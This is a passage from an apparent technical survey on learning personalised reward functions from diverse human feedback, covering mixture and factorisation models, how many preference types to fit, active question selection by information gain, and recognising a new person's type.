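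The users give good/bad labels to single trajectory segments instead of comparing pairs. The probability of "good" is the logistic function of the segment's average reward. Adding a constant to the reward therefore changes these probabilities, though it would cancel out of a comparison. To use the method with pairs, one would replace the average reward with the difference between the two segments' rewards.

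In each round, the algorithm first assigns every user to the group that best explains their labels. It then retrains each group's reward network on everyone's labels, weighting members' labels by 1 and everyone else's by 0.05. Because of this small weight, called the "leak", a group with one member still learns from the rest of the population.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that the leaky version keeps improving a single objective. If the groups have equal, fixed prior shares, the objective for each user is, up to constants,

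log L(own group) + 0.05 × Σ log L(other groups)

This equals 0.95 × log L(own group) plus 0.05 times the sum of log L over all groups. The second term is the same whichever group the user is in, so moving the user to the best-fitting group can only raise the total. Retraining also raises it, because it maximises this same weighted sum. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the objective is bounded above and its value must converge.

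The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final grouping is good. With Ana alone in type 1, a leak of 0.05 reduces that type's weight from infinity to 3.0, but Ben still fits type 2 better and stays there. A leak of 0.15 would move him. The theorem also requires each round of retraining to improve the objective, which a few passes of a stochastic optimiser may not do. Because the prior shares are fixed, the method doesn't estimate mixing weights, although one can count the members of each group afterwards.

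The experiments used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user scored a segment by a weighted sum of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and called it good if the score was above 0.5. For the clustering test, each user labelled 50 segments. The silhouette score measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much closer users' true weights are to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group.

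| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression per user, then clustering | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Neural network per user, then clustering | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

Unlike PREC, the logistic regressions had access to the three true qualities. PREC's advantage is negligible with two groups but large with five, probably because errors in 30 separate models matter more when the groups lie close together.

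The second test trained one policy per group and measured how well it suited each user in that group. Users gave 50 labels in two tasks and 100 in the other two. With three or five groups, PREC scored highest in all four tasks under each of three ways of combining users' scores, including one that counts only the worst-off 30% of users. PREC mostly kept this advantage when simulated mistakes changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

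The leak and the pretrained network helped more on some tasks than on others. For the one-legged hopper, the average user score was 0.766 with both, 0.747 with only the pretrained network, and 0.643 with only the leak. For the two-legged "cheetah", removing both reduced the score only from 0.798 to 0.786.

The ranking of the methods changed with the number of labels per user. In the hopper task, a separate model for each user overtook PREC on average score once every user had given 500 labels. When labels were very scarce, a single model for all users was best or nearly best for the worst-off users.

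The simulated population was also an easier test than many real ones would be. Every user gave non-negative weight to the same three desirable qualities, so no two users wanted opposite things. The method has not yet been tested with real users or on a physical robot.

### A continuous code for each person

A model can give each person a position in a continuous space instead of sorting people into a few types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks together. An encoder takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a normal distribution over that person's code, a short list of numbers. A reward network takes a state and a code and returns a reward. The data must show which answers came from the same person, because the encoder infers each code from several of that person's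 answers.

Computing the exact likelihood would require integrating over all possible codes, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. The bound is the average log-probability of the person's answers when codes are drawn from the encoder's distribution, minus a penalty for how far that distribution departs from a common prior. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing every detail of the answers in the code.

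They found that different codes produced rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. They therefore replaced a state's reward with the probability that the person would prefer that state to others in the data, which puts all rewards between 0 and 1. This doesn't fully separate strength of preference from consistency, since someone who answers carelessly will have probabilities near one half.

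In simulated navigation and object-moving tasks, the personalised policies succeeded more often than policies trained on a single reward function. On language data from two simulated users who judged responses by helpfulness or honesty, a small language model using the method predicted 75% of preferences correctly, compared with 50% for a single reward model. With four such users, the figures were 61% and 53%.

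These results show that learning something about the individual helps, but not that a continuous code is better than a few types. The language datasets contained only two or four kinds of user. When there were two, their codes formed separate clusters, which a two-type mixture would represent directly. Poddar and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a discrete mixture.

PREC's experiments compared the two approaches, and the discrete groups performed better. But 30 users are very few for training an encoder, and the researchers had to adapt the method to good/bad labels. A continuous code should do better when there are many people to train on and their preferences vary gradually, for example if everyone has a slightly different ideal speed. Neither set of experiments tests this on real people.

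### Weighted sums of shared rewards

A third approach gives everyone the same small set of basis rewards and lets each person combine them in different proportions:

Rᵤ(ξ) = Σⱼ λᵤⱼ φⱼ(ξ)

A discrete mixture is the special case in which each person puts all their weight on one basis reward. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn both the basis rewards φⱼ and the personal weights λᵤⱼ from linked comparisons of a language model's responses. Because the model multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown basis rewards, the fit has many local optima and depends heavily on the starting values. To choose these values, they arrange the answers in a table with a row per user and a column per question, then apply a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by a few patterns. They then maximise the likelihood with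 a penalty on large personal weights.

Even a perfect fit does not make the basis rewards unique. Replacing them with new combinations of themselves, and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate, leaves every prediction unchanged. A designer who labels the first basis reward "caution" may therefore be describing an arbitrary result of the fitting. The types in an identifiable mixture are unique except for their order.

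The advantage is that the basis is already fixed when a new person arrives, so estimating their weights is an ordinary logistic regression, whose likelihood has a single peak. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same idea, but requires the personal weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to find a person's weights. With real people, the method's personalised responses beat the default responses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 67% of the time. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling personal differences and how much from a better model of what everybody likes.

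*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* separates each person's weights into a population part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, removing the personal part changed accuracy on new answers by less than 0.1 percentage points, which was within the noise, even for people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with only five answers, the personal part reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. It also gave no reliable gain on PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries.

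The method can find personal differences when they are present. In a simulated population with strong disagreements, a person's own reward function predicted 91% of new answers, compared with 52% for a shared one. Despite the negative results on real data, there could still be differences that were too weak to detect or that the model's fixed features did not represent.

The same paper found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could recognise the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy on new answers from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve on.

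*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating a person's weights as a single point, with no measure of uncertainty. The criticism matters when a person has given only five answers, but it is not entirely fair to Shenfeld and colleagues, who calculate a confidence region for the weights and use it to choose questions.

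Dividing real people into discrete groups has so far predicted their preferences little better than using a single model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 paid workers who had compared text summaries into two groups. The groups' separate reward models identified the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone. All three accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences are too small to support a conclusion without error estimates.

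The number of answers per person is probably the best guide to choosing a model for a robot. In the simulations, a few groups worked best at 50 to 100 labels per person, and separate models worked best at several hundred. Basis rewards suit a robot that will meet many new people and can ask each only a few questions, provided that earlier users have supplied enough data to learn the basis. A small set of types is also easier to validate, an advantage that PREC's designers emphasise. A manufacturer of powered exoskeletons, for instance, has to validate the software before patients use it, and can do this for five policies but hardly for one per patient.

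### How many types to fit

All the discrete methods above need the number of types in advance. The likelihood of the answers used for fitting can't determine that number, because an extra type can copy an existing one, so adding a type never lowers the maximum likelihood. Designers therefore fit mixtures with different numbers of types and compare the probabilities they assign to answers not used for fitting.

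Myers and colleagues suggest that trying different numbers of types in this way could reveal the true number. But in their five-type simulation, described earlier, only the model with one type predicted new rankings significantly worse, so held-out predictions may not change much once the model has more than one type.

A Bayesian alternative puts a prior on the number of types and computes its posterior. If the model of each type is exactly right, this posterior concentrates on the true number as data accumulate. But *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that even the slightest error in that model can make the posterior probability of any particular number tend to zero, because the mixture keeps adding components to correct the error. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already warned of this behaviour for mixtures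 of normal distributions, and *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that such errors are common, perhaps inevitable, in practice.

These theorems mainly concern continuous measurements, so they don't apply directly to comparisons of a fixed set of trajectories, but the mechanism is still relevant. Suppose everyone has the same preferences but loses interest halfway through each ranking. No single Plackett–Luce model describes both the careful top half and the careless bottom half, so adding a second type may improve the fit even though there is only one kind of person.

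Fitting too few types does more obvious harm, mainly to minorities. Suppose 95% of people have a weight of 2 on speed and 5% have −2, and everyone answers two questions in which one clip is faster by 1. A single type fitted to these answers chooses the faster clip 84% of the time, but members of the minority choose it only 12% of the time. Yet the average log-probability of a person's two answers is −0.870 with one type and −0.852 with the correct two, a difference that is easy to miss in a small test set. In simulations by Poddar and colleagues, a single reward model likewise matched the majority's preferences and failed to capture those of smaller groups.

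A designer who relies on the average score may leave out a group whose members would then get the opposite of what they want. If answers from the same person are linked, the designer can also score the predictions separately for each person and look for people whose answers the model repeatedly gets wrong. Anonymous answers don't allow this check, because the designer can't tell whether the mispredicted ones came from the same few people.

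## Choosing the next question

A robot that picks its questions at random wastes many of them, because the clips may be almost identical or people's answers may already be predictable. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The ideal plan would cover the whole sequence of questions, with a branch for every possible answer, but finding it is NP-hard even for pairwise comparisons and a single reward function, so no efficient algorithm is known. The methods below are therefore greedy. They ask the question that looks best on its own, update the model with the answer, and repeat.

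### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a question by how much of the space of possible weights they expect the answer to rule out. The robot starts with a probability for each possible weight vector ω. After an answer q, it multiplies each probability by P(q | ω), the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer. The probabilities now sum to less than 1, and the missing amount is the volume removed. Its expected value is

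1 − Σ_q P(q)²

where P(q) is the robot's prediction for answer q, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. For a pair of clips, the maximum is ½, which the robot reaches when it predicts a 50/50 split. Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions the method needs to converge. In a driving simulation, it learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

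However, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a question with two identical clips also gets the maximum score. Whichever clip the person picks, the probability of every weight vector halves. This removes half the volume but leaves the vectors' relative probabilities unchanged, so the robot learns nothing.

Excluding identical clips doesn't solve the problem, because nearly identical ones score almost as well. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would halve the range if the passenger could answer reliably, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

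### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes scoring questions by information gain instead. This is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, measured by entropy, and it equals

H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

Here H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a 50/50 choice between two options and 0 for a choice whose outcome is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily.

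Suppose the robot thinks a person's weight on speed is equally likely to be 2 or −2:

| Difference in speed between the clips | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.98 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish between questions when the robot predicts a 50/50 split for all of them. Among these, information gain favours the question with the largest difference between the clips, because the person will almost certainly pick the one they prefer. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

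A question counts as easy here if the clips' rewards are far apart. The formula doesn't account for how long the clips are or how tired the person is. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the designer subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer. They prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best question's penalty is larger than its information gain. To use this rule, the designer has to decide how much of a person's time one bit of information justifies.

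### Information gain for a mixture

In a mixture, the unknowns are all the weight vectors and mixing weights, written together as Θ. The robot doesn't know which type will answer, so P(x | Q, Θ), its predicted probability of answer x to question Q, is the weighted average over types in the mixture formula.

Myers and colleagues choose the question whose answer tells the robot most about Θ. Measuring the entropy of Θ directly would be hard, because it contains so many continuous unknowns. But the information that the answer gives about Θ equals the information that Θ gives about the answer, so the gain is again a difference between two entropies of the answer:

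gain = H(x | Q) − average over Θ of H(x | Q, Θ)

Writing each entropy as an average of −log P turns this into

gain = average of log₂ [P(x | Q, Θ) / P(x | Q)]

where P(x | Q) is the prediction averaged over every mixture the robot still considers possible, and the outer average is over mixtures and the answers they would produce.

The second entropy can be split further to show the effect of the hidden type:

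H(x | Q, Θ) = Σₘ αₘ H(x | Q, ωₘ) + (information that x gives about the respondent's type)

The first part comes from inconsistency in each type's answers, and the second from differences between the types. The formula for the gain subtracts both. If the robot already knows that half the household wants the top shelf and half the bottom, asking "top or bottom?" reveals something about which type is answering but nothing new about the mixture. In the model of Myers and colleagues, the next ranking comes from a newly drawn type, so knowing which type gave this one has no further use.

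A question about a known disagreement can still be useful when combined with another question. Suppose the robot works in a household of two people who are equally likely to answer. It knows that one prefers the top shelf and the other the bottom, each by a reward difference of 2. It also knows that one prefers fast movements and the other slow ones, again by a difference of 2, but it doesn't know which of these preferences belongs to the person who prefers the top shelf.

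| Question | Gain if the top-shelf person is known to be answering | Gain if the respondent is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow, on the same shelf | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Favourite of four clips, one for each combination of shelf and speed | 0.47 bits | 0.26 bits |

If the robot knows who is answering, the simple speed question is enough. If it doesn't, that question is useless, because half the answers will favour the fast clip whichever person likes speed. With four clips, the choice of shelf suggests who is answering, so the robot can connect that person to a preference about speed. If the person who prefers the top shelf also likes speed, 79% of favourites will be either top and fast or bottom and slow, compared with 21% if the other person likes speed.

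The best question for learning about one type can therefore be useless for a mixture. How much information a simple question loses depends on whether the types share the unknown preference. Suppose the robot is learning whether people mind noise, and assigns equal probability to weights of 0 and −2. If both people have the same weight, a question about a noise difference of 1 yields 0.13 bits regardless of who answers. If only the top-shelf person might mind noise and the other certainly doesn't, the question yields 0.03 bits when the robot doesn't know who is answering.

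### How the algorithm finds a question

Computing the gain exactly would mean averaging over all possible mixtures and, for a ranking of six clips, over 720 possible answers. Myers and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw N = 100 complete mixtures θ₁, …, θ_N from the posterior, using the sampler from the previous section.
2. Take a candidate set of six clips. For each mixture θᵢ, simulate one answer xᵢ by drawing a type according to the mixing weights and then a ranking from that type's reward function.
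3. Score the set by how much better each mixture predicts its own simulated answer than the mixtures do on average:

   score = (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [P(xᵢ | Q, θᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ P(xᵢ | Q, θⱼ))]

4. Replace one of the six clips, score the new set and repeat, keeping the best set found.

The score is zero if all 100 mixtures predict the same rankings, and high if each makes confident predictions that differ from the others'.

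Step 4 uses simulated annealing. The search always accepts a replacement that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it leave sets that no single replacement can improve. It accepts worse sets less often as a "temperature" falls, starting at 10 and dropping by a tenth at each step. Myers and colleagues run 10 searches of 30 steps each. The 351 clips in the banana task form about 2.5 trillion sets of six, so the algorithm examines only a tiny fraction and will usually find a good question rather than the best one.

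The score is also approximate. It can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however informative the question is, because the average in each mixture's denominator includes that mixture. Each mixture contributes only one simulated ranking, so a set can score well by luck. More samples would reduce both problems, but the number of probabilities to compute for each candidate set grows with the square of N.

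### Why greedy choice has no guarantee

For some objectives, a greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible plan. One condition for this guarantee, which information gain doesn't satisfy, is adaptive submodularity, meaning that a question never becomes more valuable after the robot has heard other answers.

For example, suppose the robot is 95% sure that a person's weight on speed is 2 rather than −2. Asking the person to choose between two clips whose speeds differ by 1 then has an expected information gain of 0.10 bits. If the person unexpectedly chooses the slower clip, the robot's confidence drops to 72%, and the expected gain from asking the same kind of question again rises to 0.39 bits, almost four times as much.

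Myers and colleagues note that greedy choice would have the 63% guarantee if the robot had to fix all its questions in advance. When the questions depend on earlier answers, greedy choice can do far worse than the best plan, at least in specially constructed cases. Volume removal has a guarantee for adaptive questions, but it covers only the volume removed, and the identical clips show that a robot can remove a lot of volume without learning anything.

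The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that greedy choice works badly in practice, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### The experiments of 2021

Myers and colleagues first checked that a mixture was needed, using random questions in the simulation of 100 pairs of users described earlier. The average error of a single reward function rose with more rankings, mainly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

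The researchers then simulated 75 new pairs to compare three ways of choosing questions: information gain, volume removal and random choice. Every method fitted two reward functions to rankings of six clips. For the lunar lander task, they made 1,000 trajectories by training ten policies on random reward functions and recording 100 flights from each.

| Task | Rankings saved compared with random choice | Rankings saved compared with volume removal |
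|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | about 35% | about 60% |
| Banana task | about 25% | about 25% |

These figures are based on how well the learned mixture predicted new rankings. Averaged over the learning process, its predictions were significantly better in both tasks when questions were chosen by information gain. In the lander task, volume removal did worse than random choice.

The error in the weights was also significantly lower in the lander task, but not in the banana task. Myers and colleagues suggest that the banana task has too few trajectories for the choice of question to matter much, or that most of its trajectories already have extreme values on some feature, which makes random questions informative too. The error measure may also be part of the reason. Adding the same amount to all three shelf weights changes no prediction, so no question can reduce the error in that direction,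 which makes a difference between the methods harder to detect.

The better weights also led to better behaviour. For each of the 150 simulated users, Myers and colleagues trained one lander policy on the reward function learned with information gain and another on the one learned from random questions. The policies based on information gain scored significantly higher on the users' true rewards. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the Fetch robot because training it by trial and error would have been impractical and unsafe.

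The user studies compared information gain only with random choice. Each session had 15 rankings chosen by each method, in mixed order, followed by 10 random rankings to test the predictions. In the lander study, 24 people took part individually. With information gain, 9 or 10 rankings were enough to match the predictions from all 15 random ones, about 35% fewer. In the banana study, 26 people took part in pairs, and information gain needed about 10% fewer rankings, a difference of one or two. Information gain learned significantly faster in both studies, but in the banana study the two methods made similar predictions by the end.

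In the lander study, the two "types" were instructions to either land softly or stay in the air as long as possible. The computer picked the first with probability 0.6 for each ranking, so the same person answered for both types. The study shows that the method can separate two very different tasks without labels, but it doesn't test disagreement between people. In the more realistic banana study, people answered according to their own preferences, but the benefit was smaller. They watched recorded videos of a real robot online, and the robot never acted on what it had learned.

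Active selection had its largest advantage in the five-type simulation described earlier, but the simulation's design made random questions unusually poor. Of the 1,110 trajectories, 1,000 had nearly identical features, 100 were more varied and 10 were widely spread. A random set of six includes one of those 10 about 5% of the time, so in most random questions the simulated users ranked trajectories that were almost equally good. Active selection probably helps most when a robot has many similar recordings, as it would if it saved everything it did.

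### Making new clips and new environments

A robot that chooses questions from a fixed collection of clips can't ask about behaviour outside that collection. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new clips for each question. It learns one reward function per user. It samples many weight vectors that fit the user's answers so far, keeps a few that differ most in direction, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the user the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. Each clip shows what the robot would do if one of its hypotheses about the reward were true, so the user is in effect choosing between two hypotheses.

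The method also changes the environment. Suppose the shortest route for a delivery robot always crosses grass. Someone who picks that route may like short routes or may like grass, and there may be no other clip of the same streets that shows which. In a simulator, the method can replace the grass with gravel and ask again. Tung and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to search for the most informative environment, choosing the next one to try based on those tried so far.

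In tests with simulated users, the correlation between the true and learned rewards reached 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. Removing either the hypothesis-based clips or the environment search slowed learning or lowered final accuracy.

In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlations were:

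| Method | Carrying coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the best behaviour under the current estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All the differences between CRED and the other methods were significant except the one with random movements in the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's clips easier to compare. In the simulated delivery task, random movements in random environments had been competitive with CRED, but real people found those clips harder to interpret. A simulated user can compare any two lists of features, so a method that produces strange clips can look better in simulation than it would with real people.

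The researchers told participants what to prefer, for example that the robot should avoid carrying coffee over electronics. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a given preference efficiently, but it doesn't involve people who want different things. To extend the method to a mixture, a designer could sample whole mixtures and plan the best trajectory for each type. The designer would then have to score questions by the gain for a mixture, because otherwise the robot might keep comparing the types' favourite trajectories when it already knew that people were split between them.

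### Asking about poorly taught features

Robots often start from demonstrations, and people who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug may keep it away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from people. The robot may then wrongly conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and standard active learning has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

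*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from an automatic diagnosis that sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The method keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they showed about the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so information gain selects clips that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

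In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, the corrected starting point improved the reward of the chosen trajectories over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a separate study, 12 people who were told what to prefer taught a robot to carry coffee. The corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the result, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong one. In the simulations, mistaking a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one made the robot's initial choices worse.

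A disadvantage of explanations is that people may consider only the named feature, and then their answers don't show how important it is compared with the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance with explanations first rose and then fell as the robot asked more questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

For a mixture, explanations could do more harm. In the household with four combinations of shelf and speed, the robot learns who likes speed only because people also reveal their preferred shelf. If it asked them to consider only speed, an unknown respondent's choice would again provide 0 bits of information. The diagnosis could also fail. It uses variation in the demonstrations to find poorly taught features, but demonstrations pooled from several people may also vary because each person carefully showed something different.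 A robot that serves several people would need to know who gave each demonstration before attributing variation to inattention.

### Neural networks and crowd-sourced answers

Estimating information gain requires sampling many possible reward functions, which takes a lot of computation when each one is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this computation by letting the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. It tracks a normal distribution over these directions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate one observation at a time. The method was about five times faster than training five separate networks, and it predicted preferences at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty.

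Most of the tests used simulated answers from a single reward function, with 60 questions in each of 12 tasks. Active selection significantly improved three of the five methods. For the new method, the improvement over random questions was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing the question with the least predictable answer, which ranks pairs in the same order as volume removal. This rule did no better than random questions for either of the two best methods. Information gain was the only one of three rules that at least roughly matched random choice for all five methods.

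They then repeated the test with real people's answers from a public crowd-sourced dataset. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active selection than with random questions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which the methods could not represent.

This explanation fits the design, because every method fitted a single reward function to everyone's answers. If half the annotators like speed and half dislike it, the best single function predicts a 50/50 split on speed, and better questions can't improve that prediction. Assuming a single reward function also leads to wrong estimates of which questions are informative. While the weight on speed is still uncertain, the model scores questions about speed as informative about that weight, even though the answers depend mostly on which annotator responds.

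But the experiment can't show that disagreement was the cause. Real annotators may also have been careless, or judged the clips by something missing from the networks' inputs. The new method's result adds little evidence, because active selection had not clearly helped it even on simulated answers. Three methods did benefit from active selection on simulated answers but not on human ones. That is better evidence that something about the human answers mattered, although the test with human answers used fewer repetitions (five per task instead of 12).

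The result doesn't contradict Myers and colleagues, because Zhou and Biyik did not test a mixture. It is mainly a reason not to use standard active selection on pooled answers. Their explanation could be tested directly by simulating annotators with two known reward functions and checking whether active selection's advantage disappears for a single-function model and returns for a mixture.

### Whom to ask, and when to ask again

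A robot in a home or workplace can often choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The experiments above do not test this choice. Myers and colleagues drew a respondent at random for each ranking in the banana study, while Tung and colleagues and Merker and colleagues learned a separate reward function for each participant. If the robot knows who gave each answer, it can also use the formula for information gain to choose whom to ask. For each person, it replaces the mixing weights in its prediction with the probabilities that the person belongs to each type, then scores every combination of person and question.

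The household with two shelves and two speeds shows when the robot should return to the same person. The robot gains 0.47 bits by asking about speed if it already knows the person is the top-shelf person, but nothing if it asks a stranger. If it asks a stranger about the shelf first and then about speed, it gains 0.26 bits over the two questions, which is less than a third as much per question as it gains from the known person.

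A greedy robot could miss this two-step approach because the shelf question and the speed question each score zero when a stranger answers them. To avoid this, it has to score pairs of questions together, put both features into one question, or count learning the person's type as a gain in itself. The last option suits a robot that will meet the same people again. It gives the shelf question a positive score because the answer makes later answers from that person more useful.

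Learning the mixing weights, by contrast, requires new people. Suppose the robot knows both types but not whether 30% or 70% of a large population prefers the top shelf. Asking a new person to choose a shelf gains 0.07 bits, while asking someone whose type is already certain gains nothing. A reasonable plan is therefore to learn what the types want by asking a few people many questions, and to learn how common each type is by asking a larger group only a few questions each.

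If the robot chooses its respondents, it can't treat the share of answers from each type as that type's share of the population. In the banana study, the proportions of 60% and 40% came from the random draw of respondents and did not reflect how common the preferences were. A robot that keeps returning to one helpful person would overestimate how common that person's type is. To avoid this, it should group the answers by person when fitting the model and estimate the mixing weights from people it selected without regard to their preferences.

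Choosing questions by information gain also favours people who answer consistently, since their answers are easier to interpret. A robot that always chose the most informative respondent could neglect someone who answers erratically because they find the videos hard to follow. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of questions for each person. To limit the burden on everyone else, the penalties that Bıyık and colleagues subtract can include the number of similar questions a person has already seen. As that number rises, the robot turns to someone else or stops.

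A person's type may also change, as when a driver's mood shifts in Basu and colleagues' model. The longer it has been since a person's last answer, the less certain the robot should be of their current type. After a long enough gap, the robot should repeat a question that separates the types before using that person's other answers to refine its estimate of one type.

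## Acting on several reward functions with a new person

Once a robot has learned the types and their shares, its designer has to decide how it should treat someone new. The robot can try to recognise the person's type and follow that type's reward function, follow one compromise with everyone, or choose the behaviour that is best for whichever group does worst. The decision depends on how quickly the robot can recognise a type, how far the designer can compare rewards between people, and whether the robot's behaviour affects one person or several.

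### Recognising a person's type

The robot starts with the mixing weights as its prior and updates them with Bayes' rule after each answer. This is the assignment step of EM with the types held fixed. Suppose 60% of people belong to type 1 and 40% to type 2, and the robot asks a question on which type 1 has a reward difference of 2 and type 2 has −1. Type 1 chooses the first option 88% of the time, and type 2 chooses it 27% of the time. If the new person chooses it,

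P(type 1) = (0.6 × 0.88) / (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.27) = 0.83

Further answers to equivalent questions update the figure in the same way:

| Answers so far | Probability of type 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| First option | 83% |
| First option twice | 94% |
| Second option | 20% |
| One of each | 44% |

Choosing the second option is stronger evidence about a person's type than choosing the first, because people of type 1 rarely choose the second. Choosing the first multiplies the odds that the person is type 1 by 3.3, while choosing the second divides them by 6.1.

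The robot can act before it is sure of the type. If type 1 has probability p, the first option's expected advantage is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one third. After one answer of each kind, type 2 is more likely, but the first option is still better because type 1 would gain 2 from it and type 2 would lose only 1. This calculation assumes that a unit of reward matters equally to both types, which comparisons can't establish.

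Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort people into groups with hard EM. In a language-model test with two groups of users, every user was in the right group after four rounds of fitting. GPT-4 simulated the users by following written preferences, so the groups were probably easier to separate than real ones.

### People who fit no type, or change type

Bayes' rule compares only the types on the robot's list. Suppose a new person is indifferent between the two options in the question above and, over 20 equivalent questions, chooses each option ten times. The robot becomes 99.7% sure that this person is type 2, only because type 1 fits the answers even worse.

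A designer can guard against this by checking how well the best type fits. A type 2 person would choose the first option about five times in 20, and would choose it ten or more times in only about 2% of such sets of answers. The designer can also add a type for unfamiliar people. If the robot starts with a 5% chance that the person has no preference, the same 20 answers raise that chance to 59%. A more general version starts with a broad prior over all of the unfamiliar person's weights and learns them from scratch.

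Someone who changes type causes the opposite problem, because old answers outweigh new ones. After 20 choices of the first option, the robot needs to see 14 choices of the second before it considers type 2 more likely. If the robot assumes a 10% chance of a change before each question, the first contrary answer lowers the probability of type 1 to about 51%, and the second lowers it to 14%. But it can then never become more than about 95% sure of type 1 from these questions. Basu and colleagues' model of drivers' moods learns the chance of a change from the answers.

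### Adapting without a list of types

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* replaces a fixed list with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on answers from many people. The transformer takes a new person's answers as input and predicts that person's next choice without further training.

The paper's theory concerns a simplified network that sets the sign of each feature difference by the person's answer, averages the signed differences, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix. This average grows more slowly than the person's weights. With one feature that always differs by 1, a weight of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 therefore turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4, and more answers don't correct this error.

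The paper concludes that choices alone are not enough to adapt to unfamiliar people in this way. The limit comes from the fixed multiplier rather than the choices, because an ordinary logistic regression on the same person's choices would recover the weights, given enough varied questions.

The proposed remedy is to record response times, because people tend to answer faster when they care more. Under a standard model of decision-making, the reward difference is proportional to the average answer, scored +1 or −1, divided by the average response time. The paper tested this on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. The network predicted the choices of people it had not trained on with these accuracies:

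| Answers from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The choices came from real people, but no robot took part. With video clips, the response time would include the time spent watching. The theory also averages response times over several people of the same type, which a robot working with one new person can't do.

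### What a single pooled reward function learns

A designer who doesn't want to recognise types might fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers. If each option has its own reward and the data cover every pair equally often, the best fit makes each option's predicted share of wins match its actual share. Options with higher fitted rewards have higher predicted shares, so the model ranks the options by their share of wins.

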